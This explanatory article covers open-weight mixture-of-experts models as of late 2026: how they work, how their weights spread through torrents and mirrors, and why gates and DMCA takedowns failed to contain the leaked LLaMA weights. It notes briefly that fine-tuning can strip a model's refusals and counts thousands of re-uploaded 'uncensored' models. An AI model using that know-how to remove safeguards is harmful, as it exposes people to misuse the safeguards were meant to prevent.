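# Open-weight mixture-of-experts models: how published weights spread, what can still be controlled, and what hardware they need

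## Weights, open release and mixtures of experts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Nearly all the models discussed here are large language models, which take in text, and often images, as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce an answer one token at a time. Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published such models. Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, run only on servers that Anthropic controls or authorises, and users reach them through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests.

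Most of the largest open-weight models share a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Such a model needs a lot of memory but comparatively little computation, which greatly affects who can use it after publication.

### What the weights are, and what their holder can do

A language model begins training with more or less random weights. The training software feeds it a huge amount of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, from grammar and chemistry to a tendency to refuse certain requests. Weights are also called parameters, so a "trillion-parameter model" has a trillion of these numbers.

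Inference means running a trained model. Software loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into tokens and puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without changing the weights. Besides the weights, inference requires only a machine with enough memory and code that describes how the weights fit together, which is usually public too.

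That machine can be as small as a laptop. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) describes a trial of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. The free program llama.cpp downloaded the model from Hugging Face, the main website on which developers host models. The model then ran from a file on the laptop's disk, with no internet connection and no charge per token. A company that serves a closed model can close a user's account, add a filter or retire the model, but none of these actions affects a file on somebody else's disk.

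A researcher who has the weights can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, or switch parts of the model off and see what changes. An API shows only the inputs and outputs.

Fine-tuning alters a finished model's weights by training it further, usually on far fewer examples and at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Customers have told Amazon (2026) that they want open weights partly so they can adapt a model with their own data. But fine-tuning works the same way whatever the examples contain, so it can also weaken or remove a model's refusals.

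Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces accuracy. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, comes in three versions. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the model takes up 2.22 TB at 16 bits per weight, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits.

Outsiders can also compress the weights and redistribute the result. Mistral's official 4-bit version of its Large 4 model is about 610 GB. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that Unsloth, a separate company, has released 2-bit versions of 302 to 378 GB and a 1-bit version of 233 GB, though nobody had publicly measured how much the compression reduces quality. Users can get these smaller files without going through Mistral.

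### From closed to fully open

A closed release, such as Claude Opus 5.5, gives users only the model's answers. In a gated release, the developer offers the files, but users must first apply or accept terms. To download Meta's Llama 4 from Hugging Face, for example, a user must log in, supply personal details and agree to the licence. An ordinary open-weight release, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has no such step. The difference between gated and ordinary open-weight releases is small, because files downloaded through a gate run exactly like files downloaded without one.

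Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model fully open-source only if its developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the work as well as use it. His newest example is Olmo 3, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. He treats openness as a spectrum and puts NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, since NVIDIA has published much but not all of their training data. Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but outsiders cannot check what a model was trained on if they have only its weights.

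Some developers release their weights under standard permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, while others write their own licences. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral's licence for that model lets a company train it further and build it into products, but anyone who wants to sell access to it as a service needs a commercial agreement with Mistral. Lambert does not count such custom licences as open source, and notes that courts have not tested many of their terms.

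A model can also go from closed to open-weight within weeks. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Moonshot AI opened API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The developer keeps every control that comes with a closed model until it publishes the weights, and then loses most of them.

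### How practice changed between 2023 and 2026

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use, but someone leaked them within about a week. Open models already existed, including BLOOM, which a large volunteer collaboration released in July 2022, but LLaMA set off the releases that followed. In July 2023 Meta let businesses use Llama 2, and in December Mistral published Mixtral, a mixture of experts. Larger models followed. Meta released Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, and DeepSeek published V3 that December and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Lambert's timeline of key releases includes five more models between April and August 2025, the last of them OpenAI's gpt-oss, and another four between February and August 2026. By autumn 2026, publication at this scale had become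 routine. Between 29 October and 1 December, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Amazon each released the weights of a model with more than a trillion parameters.

### How a mixture of experts works

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that list before passing it on. Inside a layer, a component called attention first brings in information from the surrounding text, so that "bank" after "river" gets different numbers from "bank" after "savings". A second component, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. It usually holds most of the layer's weights, and in a dense model every token goes through all of it.

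In a mixture of experts, many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one. A router, which is a small set of learned weights, scores every expert for each token. The token goes through the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more. The next layer repeats the selection with its own router and experts.

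Ergo is a typical case. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the model has 256 experts in each layer, and the router selects eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared expert. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and selects four, plus a shared one.

The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns each expert a subject such as chemistry or French. The router and the experts learn together during training, and the resulting division of labour often does not match subjects a person would recognise.

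A model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are those used to process one token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones, so it uses about 5% of its weights for each token. That share is larger than nine experts out of 257 would suggest, because attention and some other parts run for every token. Published counts also differ in what they include. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that Large 4 is listed with either 49 billion or 52 billion active parameters because the higher figure includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end.

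The machine still needs enough memory for all the weights, because the next token may need quite different experts. The number of active weights determines the amount of calculation. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many weights but uses only about a quarter as many per token.

The laptop trial of Gemma 4 showed the same thing on a small scale. The largest version tested has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and it produced text faster than the 12-billion-parameter version.

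### The leading open-weight models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on most general rankings. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models with 337 points, and Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models with 323. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

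Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, two days before its own deadline. The published model had three more weeks of training than the preview and is better. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead is small on Mistral's own chart for FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Large 4 scores 19.7% there and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 19.3%. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 28% on the same test for an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it ran at maximum effort in its own testing software. Lautier places Large 4 only fifth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index.

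All three of these models are mixtures of experts:

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total parameters | Active per token | Source for the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | Metro Libre |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Mint |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 29 October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 or 52 billion | Maier |

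Three other Chinese models belong on the list. Until the K3.1 Pro weights came out, the best downloadable models were GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published in August, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both scored 32 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October. The third is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics maker Xiaomi. In Mistral's own chart, it scores 56% on a test of finding and repairing security flaws, and Large 4 scores 51%.

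These model lines were still current in late November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of user votes on the comparison site Arena, listed V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and a smaller Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, for the week of 16 to 22 November. Z.ai may take longer than usual to replace GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the company had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.5, earlier models in the same families, are mixtures of experts, so V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 very probably are too. Xiaomi has also used the design before.

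How far these models trail the closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka counts the days from the first public appearance of a closed model with a given score to the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. By that count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release and Ergo 175, compared with 71 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The lag has ranged from roughly two to six months, with no steady trend. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

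K3.1 Pro compares less well when the gap is measured in index points. It went from 3 points behind the best closed model to 12 when Artificial Analysis switched to harder, mostly private tests in October. By late November, after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Tom's Hardware put the gap at 18 points.

The lag between open-weight and closed models varies widely by task, which a single figure hides. In Amazon's own tests, K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. On a set of scientific research tasks, Astra scored 67.9%, K3.1 Pro 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. An open-weight model can therefore be about as good as anything on the market at writing software but far behind at scientific research.

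Anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space can download a 600 GB file, but running the smallest official version of Ergo requires at least four of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre processors. A developer or a government may therefore be able to influence who has a copy without influencing who can use it, or the reverse. The practical effect of publication depends on who can obtain the weights, who can stop them from spreading, and who can run them.

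## How weights spread through torrents and mirrors

Developers publish weights mainly by uploading them to a website such as Hugging Face, which sends a full copy to everyone who asks for one, or by releasing a torrent, which lets users download pieces of the files from one another. In both cases, other people can then host their own copies, known as mirrors. A model is harder to withdraw when more copies exist and when no single event could remove most of them.

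### How a BitTorrent release works

A server with a 1 Gbit/s connection would need about eight days to send an 87 GB model directly to 1,000 people. Under BitTorrent, the set of technical rules behind torrents, downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another, so the first uploader may have to send little more than one complete copy. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (Cohen, 2008) lists this as BitTorrent's advantage over an ordinary web download.

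A release works as follows:

1. The publisher's BitTorrent program, or client, cuts the files into pieces of equal size. With pieces of 16 MiB (about 16.8 MB), an 87 GB model gives about 5,200 pieces.
2. The client computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short number that acts as a fingerprint: the same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one.
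3. The client writes a description of the torrent, with the file names, sizes and hashes, and then hashes the description itself. The result, the info-hash, identifies the whole torrent.
4. The publisher posts either a small torrent file or a magnet link. As Hazel and Norberg (2008) explain in *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files*, a magnet link needs to contain only the info-hash, because a new downloader's client can get the rest of the description from other users.
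5. The new client looks for peers, the other users who are sharing the same torrent. It can ask a tracker, which is a server that keeps a list of them, or search a table that the users' own computers store between them.
6. The client downloads pieces from several peers, checks each piece against its hash and rejects any that don't match. It offers every piece that passes to the other peers.

Clients usually fetch pieces in random order, so different peers soon have different pieces to trade. A client uploads mainly to the four peers that send it data fastest, and every 30 seconds it gives another peer a turn regardless of speed. Users who refuse to upload therefore tend to get slower downloads. After the download finishes, the client keeps uploading until the user closes it. A user who has the complete files and is uploading them is called a seeder.

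The table in step 5 does the tracker's job without a central server. In *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008), each participating client picks a random 160-bit ID, and an info-hash is also a 160-bit number. The clients whose IDs are closest to an info-hash store the list of peers for that torrent. To measure the distance between two numbers, the protocol compares them bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and reads the result as a binary number. With four-bit numbers, an info-hash of 1010 is at distance 2 from a client with ID 1000, because they differ only in the bit worth 2, and at distance 8 from a client with ID 0010.

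No client has addresses for the whole network. A new client queries the closest clients it has addresses for, and each returns either peers or the addresses of closer clients. The new client repeats the query until it finds none closer, then adds its own address to the list of peers.

### What happens when one part disappears

Deleting the post with the magnet link doesn't stop people who already have the link from downloading the torrent. An info-hash in the original BitTorrent format is 40 hexadecimal characters, so anyone who saved it can post it elsewhere.

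The loss of a tracker can be more serious. Keysight's *KRPC Protocol* (2023), a technical explainer, calls the tracker a single point of failure and warns that downloads stop when it goes offline. That applies to torrents that rely on one tracker alone, but clients that also use the distributed table can find one another without it. Someone can also set up a new tracker for the same torrent, because the info-hash doesn't depend on the tracker's address. The distributed table has a weak point too, because a newly installed client has no record of other clients and needs at least one working address to get started.

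If the first uploader leaves before sending out every piece at least once, nobody can complete the download. Once other people have the full set, the first uploader is no more important than any other seeder.

But seeders also leave, which can make a torrent unavailable. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) tracked more than 46,000 torrents from Mininova, then the largest BitTorrent site, and found that 38% became unavailable within a month. It also studied 832 torrents in more detail, asking each client every ten minutes which pieces it had. When no seeder was online, the remaining users could not rebuild the file in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, they had all the pieces between them, so the torrent carried on.

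In 64% of cases, a former seeder of a dead torrent returned and the file became available again. Simulations by Kaune and colleagues suggest that users would have to seed for ten times as long as they did on average to keep files available 99% of the time. These were ordinary files from 2008 and 2009, so the exact percentages may not hold for model weights, but a torrent of weights fails for the same reason.

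### Mixtral and Grok-1

On 8 December 2023, Mistral posted a link on X to an 87 GB torrent of Mixtral 8x7B, with no explanation. Three days later, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) gave test results and announced that the weights were under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title, called the unexplained link "a neat marketing trick".

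Mistral's write-up invited readers to register for a new API, which offered Mixtral and a stronger model, Mistral-medium, whose weights the company kept private. Other developers built on the free models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts derivatives, which are models that people make from a published one, for example by fine-tuning it. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, although an earlier model, Mistral 7B, accounts for part of that share.

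Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 as a torrent of about 318 GB. The Apache 2.0 licence covered both the weights and the code (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the company released the raw model from the end of its first stage of training in October 2023, without fine-tuning it for conversation.

xAI probably gave up little by releasing Grok-1. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024) puts the model on a par with GPT-3.5, a level that many open models had already reached. The same article suggests that Musk released it because he was suing OpenAI and criticising it for keeping its models closed. That is speculation, but publishing Grok-1 did protect him from the reply that his own company kept its models closed too.

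Mistral used the method again in April 2024 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 281 GB download also under Apache 2.0. In *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, Willison (2024) described posting a bare torrent link as the company's standard procedure. Twitter users were already trying to work out the model's specifications.

Apache 2.0 allows redistribution, so everyone who seeded these three torrents had permission. The leaked LLaMA torrent of 2023 spread the same way, but without Meta's permission.

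### How long a download takes

The minimum download time is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB on Hugging Face, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That is 12.48 trillion bits, so a 1 Gbit/s connection (one billion bits per second) needs 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. At 100 Mbit/s, it takes about 35 hours. The table applies this calculation to the three torrent releases, Kimi K3, and DeepSeek-R1. The size of DeepSeek-R1 comes from a torrent listed in Academic Torrents' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

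| Model | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 GB | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 281 GB | 37 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| Grok-1 | 318 GB | 42 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 689 GB | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

Real downloads are often slower. A busy website may limit each user's speed, and a torrent can't go faster than its peers upload. If Kimi K3 had only one seeder, uploading at 20 Mbit/s from a home connection, the first full copy would take about a week. Ten such seeders would cut that to about 17 hours.

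Even so, a developer has very little time to withdraw a model before others can copy it. If Moonshot AI had withdrawn Kimi K3 after one day, anyone with a 1 Gbit/s connection could already have downloaded it almost seven times.

### Whether any copy survives

Suppose 1,000 people have a copy of a model, and each of them deletes it with probability 0.99, independently of everyone else. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

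0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies remain, and one is enough to start distribution again.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because people often delete a model for the same reason, such as the release of a better one. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A new law could also make many people delete their copies at once. A 1% chance of an event that makes all 1,000 holders delete their copies would raise the chance that none remains from 0.004% to slightly more than 1%.

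Copies can also share a host. One company can remove every mirror on Hugging Face, so a thousand mirrors there do not count as a thousand independent copies. But news that a model is about to disappear may prompt people to save copies they would otherwise have deleted, making survival more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

The number of holders matters just as much, and very large files probably have fewer of them. Kaune and colleagues found no link between file size and a torrent's survival, but the files people shared in 2009 were far smaller than today's largest models. Kimi K3, for example, takes up more than three-quarters of a 2 TB drive. The DeepSeek-R1 torrent on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, at one point had 30 downloads and 15 complete copies online. A later snapshot of the torrent's page, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 54 downloads but only 14 complete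 copies, so most people who downloaded the model did not stay to seed it.

If there are 15 holders instead of 1,000, and each still has a 99% chance of deleting the weights, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^15, or about 86%. If each holder's chance of deleting them is 50%, that falls to about 0.003%. A small group of committed seeders can therefore preserve a model about as well as a much larger group whose members will each probably delete it.

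A model can still exist when its torrent is dead, because people may have copies from elsewhere. Even a copy on a disconnected disk preserves the model, although nobody else can download it until the owner puts it back online.

### Downloads, mirrors and derivatives today

Most people now get open models from central repositories instead of torrents. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Lambert and Brand note that substantial traffic also goes through other repositories such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China.

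Free hosting removes much of the reason to use a torrent, because the developer doesn't need its users to share the cost of distribution. Olmo's developer, Ai2 (2026), announced in August that Hugging Face was exempting its downloads from the usual speed limits and roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes. That is enough space for more than 1,200 copies of Kimi K3.

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 of the most important open language models. By March 2026, these had been downloaded 2.04 billion times from Hugging Face, six times as many as a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads. Among the largest models, DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May, Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million and Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million.

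These numbers are a poor guide to how many complete copies exist. Hugging Face counts any request to the address where it hosts a model's files as a download, so automated tests and repeated requests inflate the total. The count can also be much too low, because a company may download a model once and then run it on hundreds of its own machines.

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven inference providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. A provider needs the weights on servers it uses, so deleting the original files from Hugging Face would not have stopped these services. The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, links to ModelScope as well as Hugging Face, and Dell lists the model in a catalogue for its servers.

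Derivatives add many more copies of a model's weights, exact or altered. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026 and 151,448 in a later report quoted by Constellation Research. According to the later report, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared per day over the first seven months of the year. Unsloth, which made the compressed versions of Mistral Large 4, is the third-largest source of derivatives.

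According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, as individuals and small groups compressed, adapted and redistributed other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models that had been modified at least twice.

The most detailed count of re-uploads covers models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 per model. Most of the copies came from accounts that had not made the original modification. 10a Labs concludes that these models stay available even if the original uploader removes them, partly because users also copy them to other services such as Ollama,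 which distributes models to run on personal computers.

This is convincing if only the original uploader withdraws a model, but less so if Hugging Face removes the model, because all 8,164 copies are on its site. Three accounts made 52% of them. One of those accounts, with about 11% of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A few active uploaders can make a model much easier to find, but many copies can be lost at once if one of their accounts disappears.

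### How hashes identify a copy

Someone who downloads weights from a mirror needs a way to check that they match the developer's. Hugging Face stores the size and a standard SHA-256 hash of each large file. This record is visible even for small uploads, such as Kefpull's *reupload original .torrent for the file (please seed)*, in which a user asks others to keep a torrent alive for people who don't use Hugging Face.

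To check a copy, the user computes the SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the hash on the developer's own page. If they match, the file can be treated as identical to the developer's, no matter who hosted it, because there are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes and an accidental match is extremely unlikely.

The correct hash has to come from a source the user trusts, because anyone who uploads an altered model can publish a matching hash for the altered files. A familiar description doesn't show that the weights are authentic, because anyone can copy the text without copying the weights. Other Hugging Face accounts have reposted the text of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, for example. A match with the correct hash shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the model is safe or free of hidden flaws.

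BitTorrent clients make the same check automatically on every piece. The newer version of the protocol also gives each file its own hash, so identical files have the same hash even in different torrents. The older version joins the files together before cutting them into pieces, which makes such matches harder to spot.

Any change to the weights, including fine-tuning and quantisation, produces a new hash, even if the model's answers barely change. Splitting the same weights into files of a different size also produces new file hashes. A website that blocks files by hash can therefore stop exact copies but will miss even slightly altered ones.

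A user can't tell from a new hash alone whether a file is a legitimate compression of the original, a dangerous modification or a different model. To trace an altered copy to its source, someone has to compare the weights or rely on the uploader to name the original. Hugging Face provides a tag for naming the original, which Lambert and Brand use to count derivatives, so their totals leave out any copy whose uploader did not fill it in.

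## Download gates and takedown notices

A developer can try to limit who has a model by screening people before they download it or by asking websites to remove copies afterwards. Meta tried both with LLaMA in early 2023, but neither kept the weights from anyone determined to get them.

### How a gate works, and why one leak defeats it

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and required anyone who wanted the weights to apply. It decided each application separately. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* lists the eligible groups: academic researchers, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Successful applicants agreed to a non-commercial licence, and Meta sent them a personal download link.

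Later gates, such as the one for Llama 4, are often lighter and let businesses through too.

A gate gives the developer a record of who has the files and an agreement it can try to enforce. A personal link may also help trace a leak. But an applicant's affiliation reveals little about what they will do with the model. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software engineer and 4chan user Alfredo Ortega built a chatbot on LLaMA, and other people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega noted that his download was legitimate.

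Nothing technical stops an approved person from passing the files on. Suppose a developer approves n people, and each of them leaks the weights with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For illustration, suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% with 20 people, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. A gate that admits a whole research community therefore can't protect weights for long. The number of people with access is also larger than the number of approved applications, because colleagues may have access to the same disk and an outsider may break into it.

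### The LLaMA leak

Meta's download gate lasted about a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly and several torrents were soon available. Someone also opened a pull request, or proposed change, asking Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's GitHub page. The next day, another pull request proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

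Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson defended the release strategy but told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process." Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company also said it would keep sharing its models with researchers.

The leaker had left their personal download link in the torrent, apparently by accident. Shawn Presser, a developer, noticed that the link still worked and published a script that used it, in the GitHub repository *shawwn/llama-dl*. The script downloaded all four sizes of the model, 235 GB in total, in 98 minutes. The torrent would have taken about six hours at the speeds Presser saw on 4 March. When The Verge asked whether he had downloaded the weights from 4chan, Presser replied that he had got them from Facebook.

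Meta disabled the link a couple of hours after the repository appeared. This was the only step it could take alone, and it came too late. Presser uploaded the files to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and changed the script to download them from there. He had also opened the torrent in a BitTorrent client, which accepted his files and began sharing them at once, showing that they were identical to the leaked ones.

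On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies of the model it hosted. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted a warning on one of the affected pages and invited Meta and the uploader to discuss the matter there in public. Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

On 20 March, OpSec Online sent GitHub a copyright notice on Meta's behalf. Meta (2023) named only one repository, Presser's llama-dl, but added that all or most of its forks (other users' copies of it) infringed to the same extent. Because the network of llama-dl and its forks contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

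Presser's repository contained a script and instructions for downloading the weights, which were stored on R2. If the forks were ordinary copies, none of the 403 repositories GitHub removed contained the weights. Meta's notice did not mention the files on R2 or the torrent.

According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the directions. GitHub restored them, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action.

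New copies also appeared on Hugging Face despite the earlier removals. The user Neko-Institute-of-Science published a converted version of the smallest model as *LLaMA-7B-HF*, with a torrent link for all four sizes. The torrent's name includes the date 4 April 2023, about a month after Meta's first requests, and the page was still online in November 2024. By then the leaked model mattered much less, because Meta had published several stronger ones.

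### Notice and takedown in the United States

Meta's notice to GitHub relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. A website can be liable for copyright infringement when its users upload other people's work. As GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains, the law protects a host from this liability if the host follows a set procedure for removing material. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. On GitHub, the procedure goes roughly like this:

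1. The copyright owner, or an agent such as OpSec, writes to the host and identifies both the protected work and the place where the infringing copy is. Mass Law Blog notes that this is typically a web address.
2. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears under penalty of perjury to have the owner's authority. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing may have to pay damages. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* also asks senders to consult a lawyer and suggests contacting the user first.
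3. The host checks that the notice is complete and disables the material. In GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the company promised to give users a chance to fix problems first where possible, and to leave forks alone unless the notice explicitly includes them.
4. The user can do nothing, in which case the material stays down, or send a counter-notice. A counter-notice must include the user's name and address, a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
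5. The host passes the counter-notice to the copyright owner.
6. The owner can now sue. If it does not, the material returns after 10 to 14 days, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

The host removes material when it receives a valid notice, and restores it if it then receives a valid counter-notice and nobody sues. It never decides who is right about the copyright. A weak claim can therefore succeed if the user does not contest it, and once the user does, even an owner with a strong claim has to sue to keep the material down.

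Few users contest a notice. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) reports that GitHub processed just over 2,000 notices in 2023, and that users contested or senders retracted only 35 of them, which kept 65 repositories online. The LLaMA notice accounted for about 2% of the repositories affected that year. The low number of disputes does not show that the other notices were justified, because a user with a good case may still not want to give a large company their home address and risk a lawsuit.

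Takedown notices can also cover too much. In 2026, Anthropic used a takedown request to remove from GitHub more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. It later narrowed the request to 96, saying the original had affected more accounts than the company intended.

Takedown notices work because hosts want to keep their safe harbour. Someone who keeps the weights on a disk at home is not hosting them for anyone else, so they have no safe harbour to lose and no web address to name in a notice. The copyright owner could sue that person directly, but would first have to find them. Torrents are also hard to take down, because the files sit on users' own machines and the download still works after any page listing the link is removed.

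Even when a host cooperates, a takedown notice covers only the locations it lists. Users can upload the weights again at a new address, and the owner must then find the new copy and send another notice. GitHub prohibits re-posting removed material and can suspend the accounts of users who do so. Suspension does little to deter someone with a new account, though it is a serious threat to a developer with years of work on the site.

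### Whether copyright protects weights

A takedown notice depends on a copyright, and Meta may not have had one in LLaMA's weights. US copyright law protects original expression by a human author, but not facts, ideas or methods. GitHub tells people who send notices that facts and data are generally not copyrightable.

The main argument against copyright protection for weights is that no person writes them. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the numbers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The cost of training does not help the developer's claim either. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not make its alphabetical listings original, as copyright requires.

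Opponents of copyright protection also point out that weights are functional. Training set each number to a value that helped the model predict text, and nobody chose it to express something. Opponents sometimes add the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if the underlying idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways. This argument is weaker because training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce quite different weights with about the same abilities.

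A developer can reply that human choices shape the result throughout. Its staff select and filter the training text, design the model, write example answers and decide how the model should behave. Photographers get copyright in their pictures even though a camera records the image, and computer programs are protected even though they are functional. *Feist* also helps the developer, because the court accepted that an original selection or arrangement of facts can qualify for copyright.

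But most of these choices are visible in the training data and the code, which copyright may protect separately. No engineer could predict or recognise a particular weight, whereas a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like. The case against protection therefore seems stronger under US law, at least for a model that has only been through its first stage of training. It is less clear for a model that staff have fine-tuned on many answers they wrote themselves.

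No US court appears to have settled the question. The nearest ruling came in a suit that the novelist Michael Chabon and two other authors brought against Meta, claiming, among other things, that the LLaMA models were unauthorised derivative works of their books. Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that Judge Chhabria found the theories implausible and granted Meta's motion to dismiss in November 2023. The ruling addressed whether the authors had rights in the weights, not whether Meta does, and it is possible that nobody does.

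The llama-dl dispute could have produced an answer, because Meta had to sue to keep the repository offline after the counter-notice. But Meta had good reasons not to sue. The repository mattered little in practice by then, and a defeat would have weakened every later notice about weights, from Meta or anyone else. Meta's position was also somewhat embarrassing. Plagiarism Today notes that commentators found it ironic for Meta to train a model on other people's copyrighted work without permission and then use copyright to protect the model.

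Contracts are only a partial substitute for copyright. An approved researcher who agreed to Meta's terms may be liable for breaking them, but someone who downloads the weights from a torrent never agreed to those terms. Developers want copyright protection because it would bind that person too.

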